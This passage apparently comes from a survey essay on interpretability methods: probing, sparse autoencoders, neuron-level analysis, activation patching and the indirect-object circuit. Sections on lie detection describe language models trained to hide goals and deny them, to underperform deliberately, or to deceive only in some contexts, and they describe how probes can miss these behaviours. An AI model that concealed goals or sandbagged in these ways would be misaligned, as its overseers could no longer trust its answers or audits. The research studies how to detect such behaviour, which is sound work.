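Harding turns the three conditions mentioned earlier into tests without choosing between theories of representation. The tests are whether the activations carry information about a property, whether the network uses that information to perform the task, and whether the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. To apply them, a researcher divides the network at some layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output.

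Othello-GPT is a good case for trying out the tests. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained this transformer on millions of transcripts of the board game Othello, which list moves such as A4 or E6 but contain nothing about the rules or the board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on who holds which squares. Yetman reports that up to 99.99 per cent of the model's moves were legal. When Li's team retrained it without a quarter of the possible games, 99.98 per cent of its moves in ordinary games were still legal. Yetman concludes that the model cannot be looking up memorised sequences.

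To test for information, Li's team trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probes got fewer than 2 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter in a network with random weights. Information here means mutual information, the uncertainty about one thing that knowing another removes:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If a disc is equally likely to be black or white, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If a reading of the activations gives the right colour 90 per cent of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reading provides about 0.53 bits of information about the colour.

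Decoding information from a network's internal state does not show that the network uses that information. Millière and Buckner compare decoding to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent it. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), representation also requires later processing that is sensitive to what the state is about.

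Li's team tested whether the network uses the board state that the probe decodes. They changed the activations until the probe's output changed for one disc, then let the network finish its computation. The model's predictions shifted to the moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no real game could have produced that board. Judged against the edited board, the predictions averaged about 0.1 errors per position, compared with more than 2.5 without the edit.

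These edits also show what misrepresentation would be. After one of them, the network treats a white disc as black and predicts moves that are illegal on the actual board. Harding also describes a correcting intervention, which repairs a wrong internal state on an input where the model fails. For Othello-GPT, an experimenter would take one of its rare illegal moves, check whether the probe decodes the wrong board, and test whether correcting the internal board state makes the model predict a legal move.

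Yetman rejects the third condition. A driver who stays on the highways does just as well with a map that gets only the highways right, so an inaccurate representation need not explain any failure. That is true, but safety researchers have reason to keep the condition. If a harmfulness feature is inactive on a request, they need to be able to ask whether the request is harmless or the model has misjudged it.

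Li's team needed nonlinear probes for the Othello model because linear ones got about a fifth of the squares wrong. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) later found that linear probes work almost perfectly if they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The model predicts moves for both players, so it can use these categories on every turn. Editing the model's representation of the board also became simpler, because adding a direction was enough. A realist can say that the network had its own categories and that the first experimenters tried the wrong ones. An instrumentalist can call the new categories more convenient, but then has to explain why one change of categories simplified both reading and editing.

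It is less clear how the model works out the board and how much of it the model tracks. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) presents evidence that the network relies on many narrow rules, each covering a limited set of positions, rather than one general procedure. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained similar models further to output the board. The boards were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the correct ones, which suggests the models may track only as much of the board as they need to move legally. Yetman objects to tying a representation to one task, as Harding does, because a map of Toronto should help with any journey across the city. By that standard, Othello-GPT's representation of the board is less like a map than the first results suggested.

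### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers who looked for a representation of the Othello board inside a network could check what they found against the real board. Researchers using sparse autoencoders can't do this, because nobody has a list of the correct features to compare with the dictionary. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders also produce plausible-looking features for networks with random weights, so a sensible label does not show that the model learned the feature.

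In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested a strong form of realism about these features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain such a set.

The training objective of a sparse autoencoder balances two penalties, one for errors in reconstructing the activation and one for using many features at once. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square using two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can give every combination its own feature and describe the blue square using only one. The second penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though the six features can already describe every combination.

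Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and two for the newer Gemma 2 2B. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how well the result reproduced the activations. Some insertions reduced the error, which means the smaller dictionary was missing information. Others increased it, because the smaller dictionary already contained similar information and the insertion duplicated it.

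Leask and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of another sparse autoencoder. It broke an "Einstein" feature down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Larger dictionaries add features that smaller ones miss, but they also introduce features that combine simpler ones, so making them larger is unlikely to produce a canonical set. They recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

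Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a general feature, such as one for words that begin with a certain letter, can fail to activate on particular words because a more specific feature has absorbed its role. The general feature's label would then be wrong for those words, though still right for most others.

Dennett expects several good descriptions of the same data, so none of this counts against his view. A realist can also answer that one description may fit the network's own processing better than the others. If later layers respond to "Germany" separately from the rest of "Einstein", removing that component should change answers about Einstein's nationality but not answers about physics. If the components have no separate effects, the compound is the better candidate for the unit the model uses. Harding's condition of use concerns these effects,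 which can't be tested by measuring how accurately a dictionary reproduces activations.

Directions in general may be poor units for describing a network. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering direction that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two directions that each steered towards a different behaviour, but steered towards an unrelated third when added together. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should strengthen that concept, and adding two directions should combine their concepts.

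One objection is that Hewitt optimised these directions to behave strangely, and the model may never use them on ordinary text. Hewitt replies that the usual methods are no more natural, and challenges critics to define "natural". The matching condition from the debate about mechanisms provides part of a definition, because it requires experimenters to use values that occur when the model runs normally. Hewitt also concedes that some directions may behave linearly. The experiments give reason not to assume that a direction has the same meaning at every strength, but they don't show what the directions active on real inputs mean.

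### The case for neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed hard to interpret. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), who split neurons into features, judged that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding.

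In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata returns to a circuit in the image network InceptionV1, found with Chris Olah in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread across a set of dog neurons, and the two assumed that the network was storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, which in Harding's terms means it carried information that the network did not use.

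Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, which Cammarata blames on the model's architecture. After ordinary design improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata argues that the neurons that are still hard to interpret have mostly grown by association, coming to detect things related to what they already detected. For example, one neuron in a language model came to detect "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

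Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron's poles are its positive and negative activations. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and says the figures depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it.

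*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from another Qwen model, a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. AI agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a harder test because the descriptions had to work on new text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

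The replies have been mixed. In a LessWrong post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation of one prediction may therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if every neuron has a clear label. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 per cent estimate separately.

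Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, largely support Goodfire. They looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron raises the score of "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, even though it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

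Neurons have an advantage in this dispute because they are parts of the network as built, so researchers do not have to train a second network to find them. But the label on a real neuron can be only an interpretation, as the "John" neuron shows. Even when individual neurons are readable, combinations of neurons may also carry information. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes how sparse autoencoders found curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons, in the same network that Cammarata re-examined.

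Both sides may be partly right. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that a network can contain several kinds of representational state in several formats. Some facts might depend on one neuron and others on a direction across thousands of neurons. Practical success will not settle the matter. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap find that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers' better performance does not show that they are the model's real units.

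### New inputs and claims of absence

For safety, the debate matters most when a claim extends beyond the inputs researchers have tried. Suppose a feature has predicted refusal on 10,000 test prompts. An instrumentalist can expect it to predict refusal on similar prompts, just as an insurer can predict claims from postcodes without knowing why postcodes matter. But attackers look for jailbreaks that don't resemble the test prompts, and the feature's past accuracy is weak evidence that it will work on those.

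A realist has an additional reason to expect the feature to predict refusal on new inputs. If the feature represents harmfulness and later layers use it to determine whether the model refuses, it should predict refusal wherever that mechanism operates. But the realist still has to show that the mechanism operates on the new inputs. Othello-GPT's board representation passed demanding tests of whether the model uses it, but it may still depend on narrow rules that fail in unusual positions.

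Realists and instrumentalists both need to test an explanation on inputs that could break it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, suggests gibberish, jailbreaks, and prompts with new patterns that the model must learn on the spot. It also proposes a simple test of whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt. An instrumentalist whose description passes on a wide range of such inputs has better support for a prediction than a realist who has tested only familiar ones.

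Without realism about features, a list of them is weaker support for the claim that a model does not represent something. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes the weak hypothesis that some features are directions from the strong hypothesis that all of them are. Finding many meaningful directions supports the weak hypothesis, but only the strong one would justify treating a search through directions as a search through everything the model represents. Even then, researchers would need a complete dictionary of features, and Leask and colleagues found features in larger dictionaries that smaller ones had missed.

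Researchers can list every neuron in a network, but the list does not show what the neurons do together. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact in a model usually requires changing many neurons. A mechanism for deception could be spread out in the same way. In a network with a million neurons, and so two million poles, the unexplained 2 to 4 per cent would still be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

Someone who rejects realism can still claim that something is absent from a model, if the claim is about effects rather than contents. Egan's view suggests this approach, since whether any state "represents deception" depends partly on the gloss. If removing everything that a description leaves out never changed the target behaviour, the omitted parts would not matter to that behaviour, whatever they represented. Researchers could establish this without the one true inventory of features, but they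 would need to cover every input to which the claim applies. Average loss is a poor substitute for that coverage, because a rise of 2.9 per cent could mean 2.9 per cent on every text, or 290 per cent on one text in a hundred and nothing on the rest. A mechanism that acts only on rare inputs would produce the second pattern.

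## Evidence from reading activations

The simplest evidence about a network comes from recording its activations without changing them. Recording takes little compute, so researchers can do it on millions of texts, and most claims about features start from these recordings. Recordings show only associations, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, and an apparent association can be an artefact of the tool used to find it.

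### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, researchers run a model on labelled examples and save its activation at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a classifier that predicts each label from the activation alone. A linear probe measures how far the activation lies along one direction and compares the result with a threshold. In the refusal example, harmful requests averaged 6.4 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and harmless ones 1.4, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 3.9. The new request scored 3.6, so this probe would classify it as harmless.

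Researchers score a probe on examples not seen in training. Accuracy is the share of those examples it classifies correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on positive and negative examples, so always guessing the more common class gives no advantage. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

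A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor detector. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified statements by AI agents. At a threshold that falsely flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the transcripts that contained falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as it processed transcripts produced by Google's Gemini. The result therefore concerns GLM's activations when it reads falsified statements, not Gemini's internal state when it produced them.

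### Control tasks

According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued the linguistic information they could decode from networks. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe has learned rather than anything the model has computed.

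Their remedy was to train a second probe of the same design on meaningless labels. In part-of-speech tagging, the real task is to give each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

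Suppose 900 of the 1,000 words in a test have their usual tag, as "dog" does when it is a noun. A probe that has only memorised each word's usual tag scores 90 per cent on the real task and about 100 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity is about −10 points. Another probe decodes grammatical role from the activation and memorises little. If it scores 95 per cent on the real task and 30 per cent on the control task, its selectivity is 65 points. The probes' accuracies on the real task differ by only 5 points, but the first probe gives no evidence that the model has analysed the grammar.

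Hewitt and Liang found real differences of this kind in ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer only because word identity is easier to recover there.

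*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can have learned the random labels. Its prompting method, which uses no separate classifier, scored 74.48 per cent on the control task. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore more reliable for comparing probes of the same kind than for comparing different methods.

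A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by decoding position. One control therefore shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other. This rules out position as the whole explanation but does not show that the model uses what the probes decode.

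### Truth and belief

Truth is harder to probe for, because it correlates with many other properties in any set of statements that researchers can label. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. The probes did well on topics left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on LLaMA 30b and tested them on negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

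The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of ordinary scientific statements, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned something that matched truth in the original data, such as "true and contains no negation".

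A second method, by Collin Burns and colleagues (2022), needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and relies on the fact that exactly one of the two is true. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises the sum of two penalties:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first penalty makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. But a probe that gives 0.97 to every plain statement and 0.03 to every negated one has a total penalty of 0.0009, whether or not the statements are true. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly this at the last layer, where the averages were 0.968 and 0.035. Their accuracy across training runs was 50 to 57 per cent.

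Better data can fix probes' failure on negations. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95 per cent accuracy. A comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports that probes on LLaMA-2-70B often carried over to negated statements, even where the model assigned true statements a lower probability than false ones. This is evidence against the suspicion that those probes track only how probable a sentence is. But a probe could still track "true and commonly believed" instead of "true", because the two coincide on most statements that anyone can label with confidence.

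Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions depend entirely on the uncle and are accurate, but they are not what the uncle believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like:

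- **Accuracy.** The decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence.** They fit together logically and survive rephrasing. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it also believes that the dog is to the left of the cup.
- **Uniformity.** One method of decoding works across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- **Use.** The model relies on the state, in the way a belief should work, to determine its output.

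A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy and use correspond to two of Harding's conditions for representation, while coherence and uniformity are standards added for belief. Researchers can test accuracy, coherence and uniformity by reading activations. For example, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests coherence by placing affirmed or negated premises before a statement. Testing use requires changing the activations.

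Uniformity is the most open to challenge. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require it partly for pragmatic reasons, since a model could track truth by a different method in each domain. They cite some evidence of this from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth differed between plain and negated statements about cities. But without uniformity, a probe's success on settled facts gives little reason to trust its results on disputed or hidden matters, where people most want to know what a model believes.

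### Probes for lies

Researchers in this area usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Testing a lie detector therefore requires models that believe the opposite of what they say, which are hard to make. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. In either case the model isn't lying, so a probe that doesn't flag the reply is correct.

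Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) addressed this problem in *Did you lie?* At the UK's AI Security Institute, they trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and deny them. One model treats the user as female, using feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. They kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning showed the belief, and used new tasks to check that some of the beliefs influenced behaviour.

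They then tested two linear or near-linear probes. One, following Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), is trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. The other uses the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "Did you lie?". The probes' median balanced accuracies were 0.85 and 0.81 on ordinary models prompted to lie, but fell to 0.52 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the way the lies were selected favoured it.

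In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on eight models trained to lie. Seven were of the same kinds as in the earlier work, and one was new. They trained their probes on 152,980 transcripts. The most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens at once, had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. The two probes in the earlier work had reached an AUROC of about 0.75, so poor training data and simple probes explain much of the earlier failure.

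In one comparison, two models denied having the same hidden goal in transcripts with identical structure. One model was lying and the other was telling the truth, and a probe on their activations separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe could not have relied on the words alone, but it might have detected familiarity with the goal, since only one of the models had trained on it. The probe also did no better than a simpler score based on the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it had been truthful. That score had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

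Other properties that go along with lying can mislead a probe. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three tests that separate truth from a likely substitute:

- To separate truth from likelihood, they showed the model examples in which false answers earned rewards, so that a false answer became the more probable one.
- To separate it from a character's beliefs, they had the model play someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13.
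- To separate it from obedience, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is true but disobeys, with "[11]", which is false but obeys.

Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of three tests. A new linear probe passed all three after being trained on data that included correct answers that broke instructions. Like the results on negation, this suggests that probes often fail because of their training examples and not because the model lacks the information. But the tests rule out only three substitutes, so the new probe could still be detecting a different one.

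The two groups also disagree about whose belief counts when a model plays a character. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even when the character would believe it. Hollinsworth and colleagues allow that a character might have beliefs of its own. A probe's reading of the same activation can be right by one definition and wrong by the other, so more accurate measurement cannot resolve the disagreement.

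Neither definition covers all deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026), some models reliably misled people without saying anything false. A safety claim based on a truth probe should therefore be limited to lies and not extended to deception in general.

### How features get their labels

Researchers use a probe to look for a property they have already chosen, but a sparse autoencoder gives them thousands of unnamed features whose meanings they have to work out. They usually collect the passages on which a feature is most active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. If a feature is most active on "Lyon", "Nantes" and "Marseille", the description might be "French cities".

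*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to score such a description. In simulation, a language model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Detection takes less compute. The model picks out which passages activate the feature, so it should accept a passage about Lyon and reject one about Leeds. In fuzzing, the model sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens activate the feature.

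A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues point out that a high score does not show whether the feature affects the output, or whether the description names the concept the feature represents rather than something that accompanies that concept.

The choice of passages can also make a neuron seem to have a meaning it doesn't have. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early transformer. A neuron's top sentences often shared a clear theme within one dataset, but a different theme in another. Any dataset covers only a narrow part of the language, so its top sentences can look alike for reasons that have little to do with the neuron. Researchers can guard against this by drawing passages from several sources and including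 some that activate the neuron only weakly.

### Random networks and dead salmon

Heap and colleagues asked whether good scores for feature descriptions show that a network has learned anything. They took Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers, in some versions keeping the trained token vectors. They also used the models as they were before training. They trained sparse autoencoders on all of these and scored descriptions of 100 features from each. As a further control, they fed a trained model a new random vector in place of each token, so that no word had a stable representation.

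In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, while the control with random token vectors stayed near chance. On the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. A high average score is therefore not evidence that the features reflect something the network learned.

The descriptions of the random networks' features may still be correct. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few word-like features, written x = Dz, where z lists how strongly each one is present and D holds their directions. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W produces WDz, a sum of the same features in new directions. A sparse autoencoder could find these features, and a language model could label them accurately. The labels would describe the input text rather than a computation the network had learned.

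Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in what the features responded to. In random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for abstract concepts should. The gap in scores was also larger for small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders can find learned features, but they object to using average scores as proof.

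Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues generalise the objection in their paper on "dead salmon". The name comes from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity. They had deliberately run thousands of statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, to show that this produces false positives. Méloux and colleagues argue that probes and even causal analyses can produce similar artefacts in random networks. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives.

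This error is especially likely when researchers search large dictionaries of features. Suppose they compare 50,000 features on honest and deceptive texts, using a threshold that an irrelevant feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. About 50 irrelevant features will pass. Some will have top examples that suggest deception, especially to someone looking for it. Testing the 50 again on new texts would remove nearly all that passed by luck, but not those that track a consistent difference between the honest and deceptive texts, such as length or tone.

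The right baseline depends on the claim. Comparing against a model with random weights tests whether a finding depends on training, and shuffling the labels tests whether an association could be due to chance. Neither baseline can show which of two learned properties a feature tracks. That requires examples that distinguish the two properties, like the arithmetic answers in brackets.

### Putting activations into words

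Some newer tools replace the fixed list of features with free text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words without being given a question, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. These tools can report things that nobody thought to probe for, but a language model can also plausibly describe information that the activation doesn't contain.

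Karvonen and colleagues tested their tool on information they knew was in the model but not in the prompt, such as facts learned in further training, so a correct answer could not come from the prompt's text. A natural language autoencoder provides an automatic check by rebuilding the activation from the description, since an irrelevant description should produce a poor copy. This check tests the description as a whole and is weaker on details. If a description mentions "a worried letter to a doctor" and the activation contains only the medical topic, the invented letter may barely worsen the copy. Researchers could remove one claim at a time and see whether the copy gets worse, but a false claim might still help by carrying information about something related.

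Descriptions of activations can also help check a probe's results. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did poorly on a model trained to underperform at mathematics and deny it, with an AUROC of 0.63. They used activation oracles, among other tests, to argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal when asked. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. This increase is better evidence than the oracle's answers, because the probe and the oracle read the same activations and could share a mistake.

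### When a probe finds nothing

A model may hold information in a form that a given probe misses. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compared two kinds of truth probe, one trained only on contexts where a model complied and the other on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts. At the final layer, the first kind had an AUROC near zero and the second reached 1.000, even on a model that reward training had taught to answer falsely in every test of a certain type. An AUROC near zero means that the probe ranked almost every true-false pair in the wrong order, so the information was still present but its relation to the probe's score had reversed.

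A probe can also miss a hidden goal because of the situation in which the model is tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with users on a free plan. With business customers, the probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate. When free users asked about the same goal, it flagged 2 per cent of the answers, no more than the false-alarm rate. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have found no sign of the goal.

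Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they help auditors decide what to investigate. Reading activations can already do this, even if a probe responds to something that merely accompanies lying. The strong hope is that detectors support statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95 per cent confidence. For that, a probe would have to work in every situation where the goal might matter, including ones its designers have not thought of. With good controls, readings can support the narrower claim that, on inputs like those tested, a model's activations contain certain information in a form that a certain kind of probe can decode.

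## Evidence from changing activations

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers have to change the activations and compare the output with a normal run. What they learn depends on the value they put in and how much of the network receives it.

### Ablation, patching and logit differences

Consider the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". An experimenter who wants to know what one attention head contributes can remove its normal output in three ways:

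- **Zero ablation** sets the output to 0. This is simple, but the head may never produce 0 on real text, and later layers may rely on its usual average.
- **Mean ablation** substitutes the head's average output over a reference set of sentences. If these share a structure but contain different names, the average keeps information about the structure and loses information about the names.
- **Resampling ablation** substitutes the head's output on one other sentence, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. The head really does produce this value, though not on the sentence under study.

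Resampling is the same operation as activation patching. Copying activations from the altered sentence into the original run tests whether the original activations are necessary for the model to answer "Mary". Copying in the opposite direction tests whether they are enough to restore that answer.

A head's output reaches every later component, so patching it can affect the answer by many routes. Path patching isolates one route. To measure how head A affects the answer through a later head B, the experimenter replaces A's output with its output from the altered sentence, holds all other heads at their original outputs, and records what B would receive. In a final run on the original sentence, the experimenter replaces only B's input, using the recorded one. Any difference in the answer must have come from A through B.

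Researchers often measure these effects with the *logit difference*. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. For a sentence x and an activation a that the experimenter replaces with ã:

LD(x) = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

effect = LD(x) − LD(x | do(a = ã))

Suppose the logits are 16 for "Mary" and 12.5 for "John". The logit difference is 3.5, which makes "Mary" e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable as "John". If patching a head changes the logits to 15 and 13, the difference falls by 1.5, or 43 per cent, to 2, and "Mary" is only about 7 times as probable. The measure ignores every other word, so an ablation that made "them" more probable than either name might not change the logit difference.

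### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. They called the task indirect object identification and generated examples from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They proposed that it finds all the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Their circuit for this contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads:

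| Class of heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copied information to signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, pass on the signal so that later heads avoid "John" |
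| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly do little until an experimenter removes the name movers |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer, first patching the direct path from each head to the final logits. They found three heads that pushed the output strongly towards the correct name, and these heads gave that name an average of 59 per cent of their attention. To check whether the heads copy names in general, they simulated each one attending fully to a name and looked at which tokens it would promote. The name was among the top five more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They then used path patching to trace back from these name movers to the S-inhibition heads, and from those to the heads that detect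 repetition.

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about where the repeated name first occurred and one about which name it is. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in these heads' outputs from specially built sentences. Reversing the position signal alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Replacing the name signal with that of a random name lowered the difference only to 2.45. Reversing both signals lowered it to −3.16.

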